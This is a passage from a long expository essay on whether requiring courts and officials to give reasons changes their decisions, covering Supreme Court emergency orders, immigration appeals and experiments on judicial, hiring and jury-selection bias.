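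Federal judges must also state in open court why they chose a particular sentence, and must say more if they depart from the range in the national sentencing guidelines. The explanation can still be minimal. Adaucto Chavez-Meza had received 135 months for drug offenses, the lowest sentence in his range. When the range later fell to 108–135 months, he asked for 108. The judge gave him 114, using a printed form certifying that he had considered the relevant factors. In *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that this was enough in such a simple case, although the judge gave no reason on the form for the extra six months.

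Several civil-law countries, where the law rests mainly on codes rather than past cases, put the duty to give reasons in their constitutions. Italy requires reasons for all judicial decisions, and Belgium, Spain and Greece have similar rules. But such a duty doesn't guarantee a full explanation. France's highest court for civil and criminal cases traditionally wrote each judgment as one long sentence, and stopped only in 2019.

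Many American appeals end with very little explanation. Federal appeals courts label more than four in five of their decisions "unpublished", which generally means later panels need not follow them. These decisions range from a single line to pages of reasoning. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, often issues a one-word affirmance after the parties have filed full briefs and argued the case. The Supreme Court sometimes affirms a lower court summarily, without an opinion of its own. Under *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), other courts must then respect the result but can't assume that the justices agreed with the lower court's reasons.

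### The dispute over emergency orders

An emergency order settles what happens while a lawsuit continues, for example by suspending a lower court's ruling until the appeals are over. The justices usually decide quickly, on short written arguments and without a hearing. Many of these cases used to concern executions. The reporter Amy Howe recalled in PBS's *Kagan criticizes fellow justices over lack of explanation* that a prisoner might ask at noon to stop an execution scheduled for midnight. The justices had no time to write much, and their answer applied only to that prisoner.

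Emergency orders now often decide national policy. The Trump administration had filed 40 applications since returning to office by late September 2026, according to Black Information Network's *Ketanji Brown Jackson Criticizes Supreme Court’s Fast-Track Cases* (2026). The George W. Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in 16 years. The Georgetown law professor Stephen Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counted the full Court's rulings on applications from all parties:

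| Term | Rulings by the full Court | Applications granted |
|---|---|---|
| About five years ago (typical term) | About 70 | 8 to 10 |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 140 | 31 |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 133 | 21 |

These totals include death penalty cases. ProPublica excluded those and routine procedural requests, and still counted 63 emergency rulings in the term that ended in October 2025, compared with 56 signed decisions in argued cases. It found a public record of only 17% of the justices' votes on emergency applications. The Court also often gives no explanation for these rulings. Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Keeps Ruling in Trump's Favor, but Doesn't Say Why* cites a tally by Vladeck covering ten weeks of 2025, when the Court granted the administration relief seven times with no explanation and about as often with at least some explanation.

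Justice Elena Kagan told a conference of judges in July 2025 that the Supreme Court had a responsibility to explain its emergency orders better. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the emergency docket "potentially corrosive" in September 2026 (Political Wire, *Ketanji Brown Jackson Criticizes Use of Emergency Docket*, 2026). She had argued in April that the public cannot have faith in a court that repeatedly allows harmful acts without a clear explanation.

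Justice Samuel Alito gave the fullest defense of the Court in a 2021 speech, which he reprinted in a book in October 2026. Vladeck (2026) summarizes and disputes the speech in *256. So Unexplained*. Alito argued that the justices were responding to other people's deadlines, and that short orders did little wider harm because they set no precedent. Vladeck replies that most of the cases had no outside deadline. In one case that did have a deadline, about a Texas abortion law, the Court ruled 23 hours after the law took effect.

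Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a better argument for ruling without explanation in 2025, when he told lower-court judges that a hurried opinion could lock the Court into a view it would reject after full argument. Justice Amy Coney Barrett shares this concern. "We might be writing sooner than we want to be," she said in an interview that SCOTUSblog reported. Both justices assume that published reasons bind a court later, as Schauer argued.

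But the Court also wants its unexplained orders to influence other judges. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), it wrote that interim orders "inform" how lower courts should use their discretion in similar cases. Kavanaugh and Justice Neil Gorsuch later rebuked lower courts for ignoring the Court's precedents (Bloomberg Law, *Emergency Docket Tops Year's Highlights at Supreme Court*, 2025). In October 2025 the Court let the administration end legal protection for Venezuelan migrants because, it said, the result it had reached in May was still appropriate. The May order gave no explanation (Vladeck, *182. Closing the Book on OT2024*, 2025). Jackson wrote in dissent, "We once again use our equitable power (but not our opinion-writing capacity)."

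In June 2025, the Supreme Court suspended a trial judge's order limiting the access that Department of Government Efficiency staff had to Social Security records. The Court listed the four factors that govern requests to suspend an order and said they favored the government, but it did not apply any of them to the facts. The government had offered three separate legal grounds, including that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and lower courts could not tell from the order which ones the Court had accepted.

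When the full Fourth Circuit ruled on the same order in April 2026, its judges disagreed about what the Supreme Court had meant, as Vladeck describes in *220. Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent*. The majority held that the plaintiffs had a right to sue, but set the trial judge's order aside for another reason. If the justices had acted because the plaintiffs could not sue, the Fourth Circuit contradicted them while trying to respect their decision. Judge Wynn, dissenting, thought an order without reasons binds other courts only to its result, much as *Mandel* holds for summary affirmances. Judge Richardson thought such orders bind lower courts in all similar cases at the same early stage. Judge Wilkinson added that a quick order from the Supreme Court at least keeps lower courts from ruling differently from one another.

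The justices also disagreed when the Court did explain itself. In March 2026, in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, the Court explained at length why it was siding with parents who objected to California's rules on what schools may tell them about a child's gender transition. Kagan complained that the majority was deciding the merits too early. Barrett replied that the Court had chosen "to say more rather than less", and quoted Kagan's earlier complaints about unexplained orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Kagan's two complaints are compatible, because a court can give brief, provisional reasons without settling the whole case. For example, one sentence naming the ground for the Social Security order would have answered most of the Fourth Circuit's questions and committed the justices to little.

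On September 29, 2026, the Court let the administration resume deporting people to countries other than their own, again without explanation, and scheduled argument in the case for December 9. Before that, it had seemed for a while to be regularly writing opinions when it granted relief.

### Opinions that "won't write"

None of these critics can show that the justices would have decided differently if they had been required to write opinions. Judges do say that writing changes some decisions in ordinary appeals. Patricia Wald, who sat on the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in a 1995 article on judicial writing that judges sometimes modify the result they agreed on, or less often reverse it, once one of them tries to write the opinion. Richard Posner, then a judge on the Seventh Circuit, wrote the same year that reasoning that seems sound in one's head can look "half-baked" on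 paper.

The Supreme Court's private papers show, for example, that in *Lee v. Weisman* (1992) the justices first voted to allow a clergyman's prayer at a school graduation. Justice Anthony Kennedy took on the majority opinion, but he told Justice Harry Blackmun in a private note, while the case was still open, that his draft "looked quite wrong". He rewrote it for the other side, and the Court ruled 5–4 against the prayer. Kennedy had less reason to make the process look good in that note than a judge who describes it in a lecture.

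Posner later became more doubtful. In *How Judges Think* (2008), he largely agreed with Hutcheson that judges usually reach the result first and find the reasons afterwards. He thought that writing catches some errors, but that a judge who has already voted tends to look for reasons to support her vote. In an interview on his retirement in 2017, he said that he first looked for a sensible result and then asked whether a precedent prevented it. He added that precedents were "often extremely easy to get around". In many judges' chambers, law clerks also write the first draft. A clerk told to reach a certain result may be unable to find sound reasons for it and still feel obliged to produce an opinion.

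Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck (1996) used justices' private records to compare their votes at conference, where they first discuss a case, with their published votes between 1969 and 1986. Justices switched sides about 7.5% of the time, and at least one switched in more than a third of the cases. Those in the minority at conference switched about 18% of the time, compared with about 5% for those in the majority.

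These figures are a rough upper limit on how many votes drafting changed after conference, but most of the switches probably had other causes. In the months between the two votes, justices read more, talk to one another and bargain over wording. Only one justice writes the majority opinion, so many of those who switched were reacting to a colleague's draft. A justice who abandons a dissent may have been unable to write a convincing one, or may have decided that a lost case was not worth the effort. Maltzman and Wahlbeck found evidence that justices switched partly for strategic reasons. Many switches also do not change who wins, because the majority is large enough without them.

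The figures could understate the effect of the duty. A justice who knows at conference that someone will have to defend the result in writing may vote differently from the start, so the records will contain no later switch. That effect might show up when a court starts or stops giving reasons.

### Courts that stopped or started giving reasons

The best-known change came at the US Board of Immigration Appeals, whose remanded cases Walker and Saywell followed. In 2002, when the board had a backlog of about 56,000 cases, Attorney General John Ashcroft made review by one member, instead of three, the normal procedure and greatly extended the use of "affirmance without opinion". The member issues two prescribed sentences upholding the immigration judge's result, and the regulation forbids any further explanation. The member must consider the result correct and any errors harmless, but doesn't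 have to agree with the judge's reasoning. An immigrant who loses therefore cannot tell which of the judge's reasons the board accepted.

Immigrants began to lose their appeals much more often. A 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association found that about one appeal in four had succeeded before the spring of 2002 and one in ten afterwards. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that the success rate in asylum appeals fell by more than two-thirds between 2001 and 2005. The share of losing immigrants who went on to the federal courts rose from about 5% to about 25%.

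Not all of this can be attributed to the missing reasons. A member deciding alone has no colleagues to persuade or be persuaded by. Ashcroft also set deadlines, told the board to defer to immigration judges on the facts, and cut its membership from 23 to 11. Peter Levinson's 2004 analysis of voting records indicated that the members who lost their places had tended to favor immigrants more than those who stayed. Their departure would have lowered the success rate even if the remaining members had written a full opinion in every case.

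The new procedure also made it much easier to reject an appeal than to uphold it. A member could reject an appeal in two sentences, but had to write an order to uphold it, and usually needed a panel of three to overturn the immigration judge. Overworked members therefore had a reason to reject doubtful appeals. If this explains part of the fall, the cause was less the lack of a duty to give reasons than the fact that the duty applied mostly to decisions upholding appeals. Comparing unexplained affirmances with the board's short opinions from the same year would not settle the matter, because members chose which appeals deserved an opinion.

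The board's decisions seem to have become worse as well as harsher. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Posner noted that his court had overturned the board, at least in part, in 40% of the 136 immigration cases it had decided on the merits in the past year, compared with 18% of other civil cases that the government was defending. But those immigrants had chosen to appeal, and the court was reviewing immigration judges' work as well as the board's.

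France made the opposite change. Since January 2012 its assize courts, where judges and jurors decide serious criminal cases together, have had to state the main evidence that convinced them to convict. The same law cut the number of jurors at a first trial from nine to six, so a change in the conviction rate would be hard to attribute to either reform. Drafting the statement can have little effect on the verdict anyway, because a judge writes it after the vote. The ballot is secret, so the judge has to report what convinced the court without knowing for certain who voted to convict.

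A third comparison, between two recent terms of Supreme Court emergency orders, is weak evidence. The Court granted 22% of the applications it ruled on in the term that ended in October 2025 and 16% in the next term, when it wrote more opinions. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the applications in the two terms raised different issues.

### What explanations do for the losing side

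Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich (2011) tested how explanations affect the public's view of courts. They gave 700 people accounts of three court decisions and varied the explanation. Some read one-sided reasons, which made the result look inevitable, some read balanced reasons that acknowledged good arguments on both sides, and the rest read a curt explanation or none. They asked participants to judge how the court had reached its decision and whether it had acted legitimately, leaving aside whether they liked the result.

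Participants found this hard. They rated decisions highly when they agreed with the result and poorly when they did not. The type of explanation mattered only to those who disagreed. This is some evidence that giving reasons helps courts keep the acceptance of people who lose, although the participants had no stake in the cases they read about. The findings also give judges little reason to pretend that a close case was easy, since one-sided opinions did not win over participants who disliked the result.

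The Fourth Circuit's judges had far more legal training than Simon and Scurich's participants, but they also divided predictably. All six who objected to giving so much weight to the Supreme Court's thinly explained order were Democratic appointees, and the six who wrote or joined opinions criticizing them were Republican appointees.

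## Experiments with judges

The Fourth Circuit's split suggests that something besides the stated legal arguments influenced some of its judges, but court records cannot show what it was. Researchers can test for such influences by giving judges the same case with one fact changed.

### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, held the highest post in the Yugoslav army and had supported a Serb force in Bosnia that attacked Muslim civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding that force's crimes. The main question on appeal was whether the prosecution also had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his support toward the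 crimes.

The researchers replaced Perišić with one of two fictional men. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which repeats the experiment with a language model, describes both. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The trial judgment was almost identical for both. The researchers also gave half of the judges a real precedent that favored upholding the conviction and gave the other half one that favored reversing it. Neither precedent was binding, but judges usually give some weight to an earlier decision on the same point.

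The precedent had no detectable effect on the 31 judges, but the share who upheld the conviction was 45 percentage points higher for Vuković than for Horvat. Law professors in a survey had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy arguments, but never mentioned either man's character.

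If the two groups of judges were otherwise alike, the defendant's character affected the decisions of at least 45 in every 100 judges. The results don't show which judges these were, because each saw only one defendant. But as a group, the judges left out the defendant's character, which had changed many of their decisions, and wrote about a factor that had apparently changed few or none.

With only 31 judges, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. Oddly, judges were more likely to uphold Horvat's conviction when the precedent favored reversing it. Posner and Saran think the small sample may account for this. They add that a judge might consider remorse legally relevant, as a sign that the defendant had lacked criminal intent. But none of the judges wrote this down, though any who thought so could have.

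In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 299 judges from seven countries and again found little sign that precedent mattered. Of the two factors, only the defendant's character had a detectable effect, according to *The ICTY Experiment*, the summary of a talk about the project.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the rulings, and at best weak evidence that the law did. According to *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the legal issue was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps damages, or of Nebraska, which does not. Some judges had to follow a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, while others had a looser standard that emphasizes where the parties live. The judges reached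 the legally correct result 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

This does not prove that the judges were biased. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2025) points out that when an experiment leaves much of the variation in rulings unexplained, the cause could be legal or nonlegal. Some judges in the accident case may have sincerely misread the law, in which case their stated reasons could be faithful but wrong.

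### What judges write instead

Judges may also leave out a reason that courts in other countries would accept. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official "Guiding Cases". Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the war-crimes appeal to 48 Chinese judges, each with one of three precedents. Among those whose precedent strongly favored the defendant, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the other two groups. The judges spent 13% of their time reading the precedent and 4% reading statutes, but only 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

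These judges gave the kinds of reasons their superiors accept, as Mashaw would expect of officials who write for a powerful reader. The 60% figure needs some caution, because each group had only about 16 judges and the seven-country experiment found much less influence from precedent. The low rate of citation is more reliable, since it does not depend on comparing small groups.

A judge who leaves out the real reason for a ruling still needs a legal ground for it. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how Chinese judges found one. They first confirmed that factors outside the law could influence the judges, then examined how the judges justified their rulings. Some interpreted a legal standard or concept to suit the outcome, or finessed the question of whether a law applied. Others found or denied that the defendant had caused the harm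 or could have foreseen it, or drew different conclusions from the same facts.

Suppose a shopkeeper leaves a crate on the pavement and a cyclist swerves around it into a car. A judge who likes the shopkeeper can write that nobody could have foreseen the swerve, while one who dislikes him can write the opposite. Either finding would look normal in a judgment. A researcher can detect the bias only by changing an irrelevant fact about the shopkeeper and seeing whether judges' views on foreseeability change with it.

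Liu and Li conclude that detailed reasoning does not guarantee transparency. It is less clear that their results show dishonesty, because Simon and Holyoak's experiments suggest that a judge who dislikes a defendant may sincerely come to think that the harm was foreseeable.

Lawyers' arguments may supply some of these justifications. Sheppard and Moshirnia (2013), in *For the Sake of Argument*, asked law students and recent graduates to decide a politically divisive case, with or without legal arguments to read. When a clear rule governed the case, participants who read arguments were less likely to follow the rule's straightforward meaning and more likely to choose the result they preferred. The arguments made no difference when the law was less clear, perhaps because participants were already free to reach the result they wanted.

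Katz (2025) found that limiting the acceptable arguments could reduce the effect of sympathy on legal decisions. In two experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, sympathy for one side influenced decisions, but less so when participants had to focus on the plain meaning of the law. Those told to consider the legislature's intention or public policy had more ways to justify a sympathetic result. This supports the reasoning behind Washington's and California's lists of invalid reasons for striking jurors, though those lists exclude particular excuses rather than limiting people to one kind of argument.

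Results from students may not apply to judges. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war-crimes appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had little influence on them. Sheppard and Moshirnia's finding shows how legal argument could weaken a rule, but judges might respond differently.

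### Writing reasons before the decision

The judges in the war-crimes experiments all had to give reasons, so those experiments cannot measure the effect of a duty to give them. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, varied that duty in experiments with serving Chinese judges.

In his first study, Liu used material that made some judges dislike a defendant. He required some judges to write their reasons before deciding and let others decide straight away. Dislike had significantly less influence on the judges who wrote first.

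Invented numbers can show what this design measures. Suppose that judges who decide straight away give a disliked defendant 30 months in prison and a neutral one 18, while judges who write first give them 22 and 18. Dislike adds 12 months in the first group and four in the second, so writing reduces the bias by eight months. The average sentence also falls, from 24 months to 20, but that alone would show only that writing made judges more lenient, not that it made them treat the two defendants more alike.

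In the second study, Liu made judges wait and deliberate before deciding, which reduced the bias by a similar amount. Much of the benefit of writing may therefore come from slowing the judge down. If so, a compulsory pause might improve decisions as much as a duty to give reasons would, but the losing side would have no reasons to read or dispute.

The third study tested delegation, in which a judge leaves the writing to someone else, as many judges do with law clerks. Delegation reinforced the judges' biases. A judge who delegates never has to find out whether the result "will write". Liu and Li (2024) later examined a version in which the judge chooses a result, AI drafts the reasons, and the judge revises the draft. They expected this to strengthen the judge's first view, but their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence.

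In these comparisons, the judges who wrote first may have decided differently because they did more work. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), reports a more direct test of the order. One group of Chinese judges wrote reasons before giving a verdict, and the other wrote them afterwards. Their case concerned a poor man who hit someone with his motorcycle while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital after her water had broken. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost far more income than the driver could easily repay. The law required the driver to pay in full, and the judges had to decide whether to reduce the amount. Those who wrote their reasons first were more inclined to follow the law.

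The dissertation describes three further experiments in the same series, which involved 184 judges in total. Judges also decided less impulsively when they read arguments in more formal legal language, or when they first had to define a difficult legal term unrelated to the case. Liu takes this as evidence that formality in general makes judges more careful. The result with the unrelated term is the least secure, because psychologists have often failed to reproduce effects that depend on such indirect cues.

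In the last experiment, Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would read and discuss their decisions without knowing who wrote them. This had no detectable effect. He suggests that the warning may have been too weak, or that anonymous publicity may do less than other formalities. The judges had little to fear from students who could not identify them or overturn their rulings.

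### Reasons for and against

In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tried a different instruction on Swedish judges. They wrote to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts and, through the chief judges, to 738 lay judges, who have no legal training and decide criminal cases alongside the professionals. Of these, 239 professional and 372 lay judges answered.

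The invented case concerned an assault outside a cinema in Malmö. The defendant claimed self-defense. One witness, Tony T, had recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking, and the judges had to say how much this damaged his credibility. Before answering, some had to write down why the conviction might affect his credibility and why it might not. Typical answers were that he had little respect for the law, or that he was testifying under oath.

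| How much the conviction counted against the witness | Professional judges: no reasons first (143) | Professional judges: reasons first (96) | Lay judges: no reasons first (201) | Lay judges: reasons first (171) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 76% | 79% | 63% | 61% |
| Somewhat | 20% | 21% | 30% | 30% |
| Clearly | 4% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Strongly | 0.7% | 0% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Listing reasons made almost no difference to the lay judges. All seven professional judges who thought the conviction clearly or strongly damaging were in the group that had not written reasons. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that listing reasons had led professional judges to give the conviction less weight, compared with 38% for lay judges. They called even the 87% figure weak evidence and considered the main result inconclusive.

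Writing reasons could remove little bias, because three-quarters of the professional judges ignored the conviction without any prompting. The groups may also have differed from the start. Judges could throw the questionnaire away, and the version that asked for reasons took longer to complete. The researchers also excluded anyone in that group who wrote no reasons. The 96 professionals who remained may have been less busy or more conscientious than the 143 in the other group, which could explain the small difference in their results.

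The right answer is also unclear. A court might reasonably learn something about a witness from a conviction for arms trafficking. The researchers treated a lower weight as an improvement, but a judge who had thought about both sides could justifiably have chosen a higher one.

### Following a rule against the equities

Liu's motorcycle case raises a similar problem, because making the driver pay in full is lawful but may not be fair. Katz and Zamir ran four experiments to test whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a formal rule in "hard cases" like this, where the rule conflicts with what seems fair. They published their plans before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

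The researchers also tested whether one decision affects the next. Suppose appeals must arrive within 30 days, and a court excuses a woman who filed late because she was in a coma. The next appellant is late because he forgot. In this easy case nothing counts against applying the rule, but the earlier exception might tempt a judge to bend it again. The reverse risk is that a court that has just enforced the deadline against the forgetful man will also enforce it against the woman in the coma. The researchers examined both risks and asked whether giving reasons changed the influence of the earlier decision. This question is close to Schauer's claim that reasons commit a court in later cases, and to Sherwin's worry that one vivid case can distort the rule.

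Katz and Zamir (2026) later compared people with language models in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They report that requiring reasons had little effect on the models, "in contrast to humans". This implies that the requirement changed people's decisions, but it doesn't show how much, or whether it made them stricter or more willing to make exceptions. Either is plausible, since someone who has to write reasons may feel safer citing the rule, or may use the space to explain why the rule should not apply. Whether a stricter decision is better depends partly on how much weight a legal system should give to fairness in the individual case.

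### Why the order matters

Liu's results are compatible with Spamann and Klöhn's. Liu found that writing first reduced the influence of dislike, but some of that influence may remain. A judge who has to write before deciding may notice that her dislike of the defendant supports no legal argument, and give a milder sentence. If the dislike still affects her a little, she is unlikely to mention it. The duty to give reasons has then changed the outcome without making her reasons fully faithful, as it did for Ben, the invented official who stopped refusing stalls when he could find no excuse.

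A judge who writes her reasons after deciding already has a result to defend, and Liu and Li's experiments suggest that she has many ways to defend it. Even an honest effort to explain the decision can therefore produce a rationalization.

Most legal duties to give reasons require only that the reasons exist by the time the decision is issued. In the US Supreme Court and France's assize courts, the vote comes before the writing, and American judges often leave the first draft to clerks. These arrangements resemble Liu's verdict-first and delegation groups more than the group that wrote first, so his favorable results provide little evidence about the benefit of giving reasons in those courts. A court could try to get that benefit by having each judge write a short note on the arguments before the vote.

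A judge may still settle on a result while reading the file, before writing anything. Liu could not control when his judges reached a verdict, only when they recorded it. His experiments therefore measured the effect of instructing judges to write first, and the effect of actually postponing the decision could be larger.

### From invented cases to real courts

Several of these experiments were too small to measure an effect precisely. Recruiting more judges is difficult, and recruiting enough to detect a very small effect is impossible. Zenker and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 13 million participants to reliably detect an overall effect as small as theirs. The best evidence that the defendant's character can influence judges is the experiment with 299 judges. The evidence for writing first comes mainly from Liu's work in one country. Independent tests of Liu's findings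 with judges in other countries would be more useful than further proof that judges have biases.

Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, explains that researchers simplify a situation to rule out other explanations for the result, but that this removes much of what surrounds a real decision. The federal judges had less than an hour to decide an invented appeal about war crimes, a subject few of them would ever handle. On a real appeal they would have had months, colleagues to argue with and clerks to check the law. Under those conditions, precedent might matter more and a defendant's character less.

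Researchers also tend to choose cases in which a bias is likely to appear. Liu's cases set sympathy directly against the law, and he acknowledges that judges do not typically face such close cases. Rachlinski, a law professor, and Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, say in their review *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (2017) that research on judges probably concentrates too much on their failings. They found no study that gives a usable estimate of how many real cases bias affects. A 45-point gap in one difficult appeal does not mean that 45% of appeals depend on whether the judge likes the defendant.

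These rulings were invented, so nobody could appeal against them and no real person won or lost. A threat of reversal might make a duty to give reasons more effective but the reasons less candid. Liu's experiment with the Peking students barely tests either possibility. His other results show how writing reasons can affect judges who have little to fear from their readers, but judges in most real courts write for an appeal court that can overturn them.

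## Experiments on hiring, jury selection and policy choices

The judges in the war-crimes experiments never wrote that a defendant's character had swayed them. People who choose employees or jurors likewise don't say that sex or race influenced them. Experiments outside the courtroom show where these people find acceptable reasons to give, and which ways of asking for reasons change their choices.

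### Permitted reasons for forbidden choices

When one candidate has more education and the other has more experience, a manager who prefers to hire a man can decide that whichever the man has matters more, without inventing a flaw in the woman's record. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of this kind of reasoning. In the first, male undergraduates chose a manager for a construction company. Of the two serious candidates, one had more education and the other had more experience.

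| What the students knew | Chose the better-educated candidate | Named education as the most important factor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither candidate's sex | 76% | 48% |
| The better-educated candidate was a man | 75% | 50% |
| The better-educated candidate was a woman | 43% | 22% |

The students valued education less when the more educated candidate was a woman. No single answer looks suspicious, because experience is a sensible qualification for a construction manager. In other studies in the series, on race and college admissions, participants changed how they weighed credentials to favor other groups as well as their own.

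Participants may have done this without knowing it. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) found that people's level of prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice. The justifications also arose while participants were still evaluating the candidates, so they were not just a tactic for defending the choice afterwards. Simon and Holyoak saw the same kind of shift in their libel case.

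Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested assumptions behind the *Batson* rule on striking jurors. College students, advanced law students and experienced attorneys played the prosecutor in a robbery and assault case against a Black defendant. They had one peremptory challenge left to use on one of two prospective jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct. The other knew little about science and distrusted statistics, a drawback for a prosecution that relied on DNA evidence. The researchers varied which of the two men was Black and which was white.

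In an experiment that Morrison describes in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, participants chose which of two prospective jurors to strike, a journalist familiar with police misconduct or a man skeptical of statistics. One juror was Black and the other white. Participants struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white, which means they struck the skeptic 47% of the time when he was Black and 23% when he was white. As their main reason, 96% gave either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the skeptic's doubts about statistics. According to Sommers (2007), in *On Race, Judgment, and Ideology*, these explanations changed with the jurors' race. Participants worried most about the journalist's knowledge of the police when he was Black, but decided that attitudes to science were more important when the skeptic was Black.

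Leaving chance aside, at least 24 in every 100 participants would have struck whichever man was Black. That is about a third of those who struck the Black journalist and half of those who struck the Black skeptic. Many of the others may have acted on the reason they gave. A judge hearing one of these explanations in court could not tell whether it was the real reason, which helps explain why judges so rarely reject one.

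The participants left race out of their explanations even when they did not know about *Batson*. A real prosecutor has a further motive to leave it out, because admitting that race played a part would lose the strike. Sommers thinks people are often unaware of race's influence as well as unwilling to admit it, and the experiment cannot separate the two. He would put less weight on denials and more on how the same person treated similar people of another race.

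These studies show whether people's stated reasons were their real ones, but they cannot show whether having to explain reduced discrimination, because they did not compare these choices with choices people made without having to explain. Some participants may have dropped a strike they could not justify, as Ben did with some of his refusals.

### Setting the criteria first

In a 2005 article, "Constructed Criteria", Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen looked for a way to prevent the reweighing. Their participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants changed their view of what the job required, rating education as more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it. They did not do this for the female applicant, nor did they credit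 the man with better qualifications than the woman. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, the bias favored women.

In the last experiment, some participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared in that group. This is good evidence that changing the criteria was a cause of the biased choices and not merely a justification people gave afterwards.

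A small example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. A committee scores two candidates out of ten. Ruth gets 9 for education and 5 for experience, and Mark gets 5 and 9. If education has weight *w* and experience has weight 1 − *w*, their totals are:

- Ruth: 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 4*w*
- Mark: 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*

Ruth wins if *w* is above 0.5. At 0.55 she beats Mark by 7.2 to 6.8, and at 0.45 she loses by the same score. Both weights are reasonable, so a committee that sets the weight after reading the names can choose the winner. A committee that has already chosen 0.55 must hire Ruth or openly break its own rule. If it hires her and tells Mark that education counted for more, that reason is also much more likely to be faithful.

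Setting criteria in advance has limits. If the committee already knows that Mark will apply, it can write the criteria around him. It can also get the same effect as reweighing the criteria by marking Ruth's education down to a 7. Agreeing beforehand on a criterion such as "leadership presence" achieves little because scoring it involves so much discretion. Some criteria disadvantage one group no matter how early the committee adopts them.

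Writing reasons before a decision is a looser commitment than fixing the criteria, and it may influence the decision less. In *Diverging Decisions?*, Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) gave 267 mock jurors a summary of a defamation suit. A maid said she had lost a new job because her former employer told a country club about a theft she had not committed. One group only gave a verdict, a second wrote down the support for each side before giving a verdict, and a third did so afterwards. All three groups reached similar verdicts.

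A fourth group gave no overall verdict and instead answered four questions, including whether the employer had acted with malice or reckless disregard. The maid could win only if all four answers favored her. Since 49% of this group thought she had proved malice or recklessness, at most 49% could have found for her, compared with about two-thirds of participants across the whole experiment. Jurors who gave a general verdict may have overlooked the malice requirement, or let the rest of her case make up for it.

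This result is compatible with Liu's finding that Chinese judges showed less bias when they wrote first. Burd and colleagues varied the maid's race through her name, but 44% of participants could not correctly identify it, and her race made no difference to the verdicts. The case also stirred little emotion. Writing reasons therefore had no measurable bias to reduce. The groups were small, and the estimate for those who wrote first was in the employer's favor, so a moderate effect remains possible.

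In a second experiment, 49 juries heard a longer version of the case and deliberated over Zoom. Juries that had to answer the four questions and give reasons for each answer found for the employer 93% of the time, compared with 41% for juries that gave a general verdict. This experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the reasons, though the first experiment suggests that the questions caused most of the difference. It is debatable whether the questions led to better verdicts. Burd and colleagues think that jurors may not have realized which verdict their answers would lead to.

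### When accountability improves judgement

Few of these participants had to face anyone who might challenge their reasons. Psychologists have run many experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed them in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people more careful and self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. Before deciding, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision.

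People who have to justify a decision can save themselves trouble by agreeing with their audience if they know what it thinks. If they don't know, they have to imagine objections from several directions, and may find a real flaw in their first idea. Once they have committed themselves, though, having to justify the decision makes them look for arguments in their own defense. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) similarly warns that accountability is "no panacea" for the failures of intelligence agencies, and recommends controlled field trials of any reform.

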